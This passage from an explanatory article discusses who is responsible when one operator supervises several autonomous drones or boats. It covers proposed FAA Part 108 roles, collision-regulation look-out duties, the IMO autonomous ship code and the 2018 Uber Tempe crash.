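The two roles are less clearly defined than their titles suggest. According to the training company Pilot Institute, the supervisor would have final authority over safe operation, while the coordinator would have "tactical oversight" and work much like a traditional pilot in command. If the coordinator wanted to ground the fleet and the supervisor disagreed, the supervisor's decision would presumably stand, even though the coordinator is the one watching the aircraft. The law firm Crowell & Moring says only some operations would need coordinators, whereas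 the FAA's fact sheet lists them as a requirement for certified operators. Michelle Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, criticises ambiguous wording in the proposal and, in *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, calls for a higher standard of accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

In Australia, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time by default, but the Civil Aviation Safety Authority can already approve a certified company to have one pilot control several. Wing has made deliveries under such an approval. A certified company must also have a chief remote pilot, who is responsible for standards and compliance across its operations. This resembles the American division between supervisor and coordinator. The main difference is that the person overseeing the aircraft in Australia still needs a remote pilot licence, whereas Part 108 would leave the coordinator's qualifications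 largely to the company.

### Aircraft that the software can't detect

Under the proposal, drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. AVweb lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. These proposed rules were contentious enough that the FAA (2026) reopened public comments in January on only two topics, right of way and electronic visibility.

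The rule would partly solve a legal problem for the coordinator. If a drone collides with a glider that wasn't broadcasting, and no alert sounded, the glider pilot may have been required to give way. The rule would do less for safety, because a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit, and the glider pilot may be no more able to give way than the coordinator was.

### A proper look-out at all times

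The international collision regulations for ships, agreed in 1972, make no exception for vessels that don't broadcast. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" in order to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. The regulations apply to all watercraft on the high seas, with or without people aboard.

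Those who think sensors can satisfy Rule 5 point out that it doesn't specify where the look-out has to be. Cameras and microphones can carry sight and sound to an operator ashore, and radar and infrared cameras are among the "available means". Software also scans in every direction without getting tired, which a person on watch at night may not be able to do. They argue that if the rule's purpose is a full appraisal of the risk, a system that does this better than a person should count.

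The opposing argument starts from the words "as well as". Read literally, they mean that radar and other instruments add to human sight and hearing but do not replace them. The international watchkeeping code, written for crews aboard ship, also requires a look-out to have no other duties that would interfere with the task. An operator with five boats and three aircraft clearly has such duties. If that operator spends two minutes on an alert from boat 2, boat 3 can travel about 1.2 kilometres at 20 knots with nobody watching its cameras. Listening is harder still, because the operator could easily attribute a foghorn heard through one of five audio feeds to the wrong boat.

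A person who watches one boat's cameras throughout the voyage can reasonably claim to be keeping a look-out, because a human is still appraising the situation. In supervision by exception, software does the appraisal until an alert sounds. Compliance then depends on whether software can legally be the look-out and, if so, how well it must perform, and Rule 5 doesn't specify either.

Under Rule 7, if there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the crew must assume that it does. Detection software, however, discards objects whose confidence score is below a threshold. Designers who read Rule 7 strictly would set that threshold very low, and the operator would then get many false alarms. One solution is to let the boat slow down or turn slightly for doubtful objects without calling the operator, and to alert the operator only when that isn't enough.

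People can fall short of Rule 7 too. In the Navy's simulator tests, two sailors saw a vessel on video but did nothing because they had no radar contact, which is close to the opposite of what the rule requires.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a separate code for maritime autonomous surface ships. Its Maritime Safety Committee revised the timetable in 2025 and was to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Until then, autonomous ships would operate under a code that no country has to apply. They would still have to follow the collision regulations, including the look-out rule.

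Member states working on the code agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, however much the software does. They also agreed that the master need not be aboard but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The draft covers remote operations centres, from which people would monitor or control ships.

These principles require someone to be responsible for every ship, but they do not specify how closely the master has to watch it. A master ashore might have a working link and a button that stops the ship, but not know to press it because the software has classified a fishing boat as a wave.

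The code is also a poor fit for small unmanned boats. It is meant mainly for cargo ships covered by the main international safety convention, which generally excludes warships and cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. Smaller civilian boats depend more on national rules, such as the UK's 2023 workboat code, which has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels.

### Who answers for an event the software never flagged?

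Suppose boat 3 hits a kayak in a harbour at dusk. Its radar missed the kayak and its software raised no alert. The kayak was visible on the boat's forward camera for 40 seconds, but the operator, following the alert queue, spent those seconds restarting boat 2's engine.

Two standards in Part 107 would lead to different answers in a similar case with a drone. A pilot may not continue a flight after learning, or having "reason to know", that the aircraft is no longer safe to fly. By that standard, an operator who had no warning has a good defence. But the pilot must also ensure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". That duty doesn't depend on a warning, and it mostly concerns what the pilot arranges beforehand, such as where the drone flies and what it does when its link fails.

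The collision regulations spread responsibility more widely. Under Rule 2, nothing in them excuses the owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamanship. An owner who sends a boat with poor radar into a harbour full of kayaks may therefore be at fault whatever the operator did.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that blame for a failure of the whole system tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. An operator of eight vehicles could easily end up in this position if the company tells them to rely on alerts, gives them other work between alerts, and then faults them after an accident for not watching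 the camera.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how blame can be divided between an operator and a company, although this operator was inside the vehicle, a self-driving Uber test car. The software detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. They also criticised Uber's safety management, including its failure to address operators' complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

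That operator had one vehicle and a clear duty to watch the road, and an attentive operator could have noticed the danger. The outcome is still a warning for larger fleets, because the investigators found fault with both the operator and the company, but only the operator faced prosecution. The case against an operator who was busy with boat 2 would be much weaker.

The law can address Elish's worry by placing responsibility on the operating organisation. Part 108 would move in that direction, and detection errors give a good reason to do so. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the ship detector in the earlier example missed about 0.6 anomalies per eight-hour watch, or roughly 650 a year with three watches a day. Most would probably do no harm, but whoever chose the threshold could have calculated the total in advance, while the operator on watch cannot know which ships the detector will miss. The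 organisation can also buy better radar, hire a second operator or keep boats out of the harbour at dusk, none of which the operator can do during a shift.

Holding the organisation responsible has its own weaknesses. A company may treat fines as a cost of business, and a supervisor who signs off thousands of flights could be blamed for failures they had little control over, just as an operator can be. Operators also need some responsibility for what they control. If the operator had been watching a film while boat 3 approached the kayak, it would be strange to blame only the company.

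Responsibility also should not depend simply on whether the software raised an alert, because a company could then protect itself by flagging almost everything. At the loosest threshold considered earlier, the same detector produces 157 alerts per watch, nearly all of them false. Nobody could check them all, yet after an accident the company could point to an alert the operator had not acted on.

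A fairer test is whether a competent operator, with the same displays and other tasks, would probably have noticed the kayak in time. To apply it, investigators need the boat's data and a record of what was on the screen, which alerts were waiting and what the operator was doing. They could then put other trained operators through the same 40 seconds in a simulator, without telling them what to expect. If most of them also hit the kayak, the fault probably lies with the company's staffing, software or choice of route.
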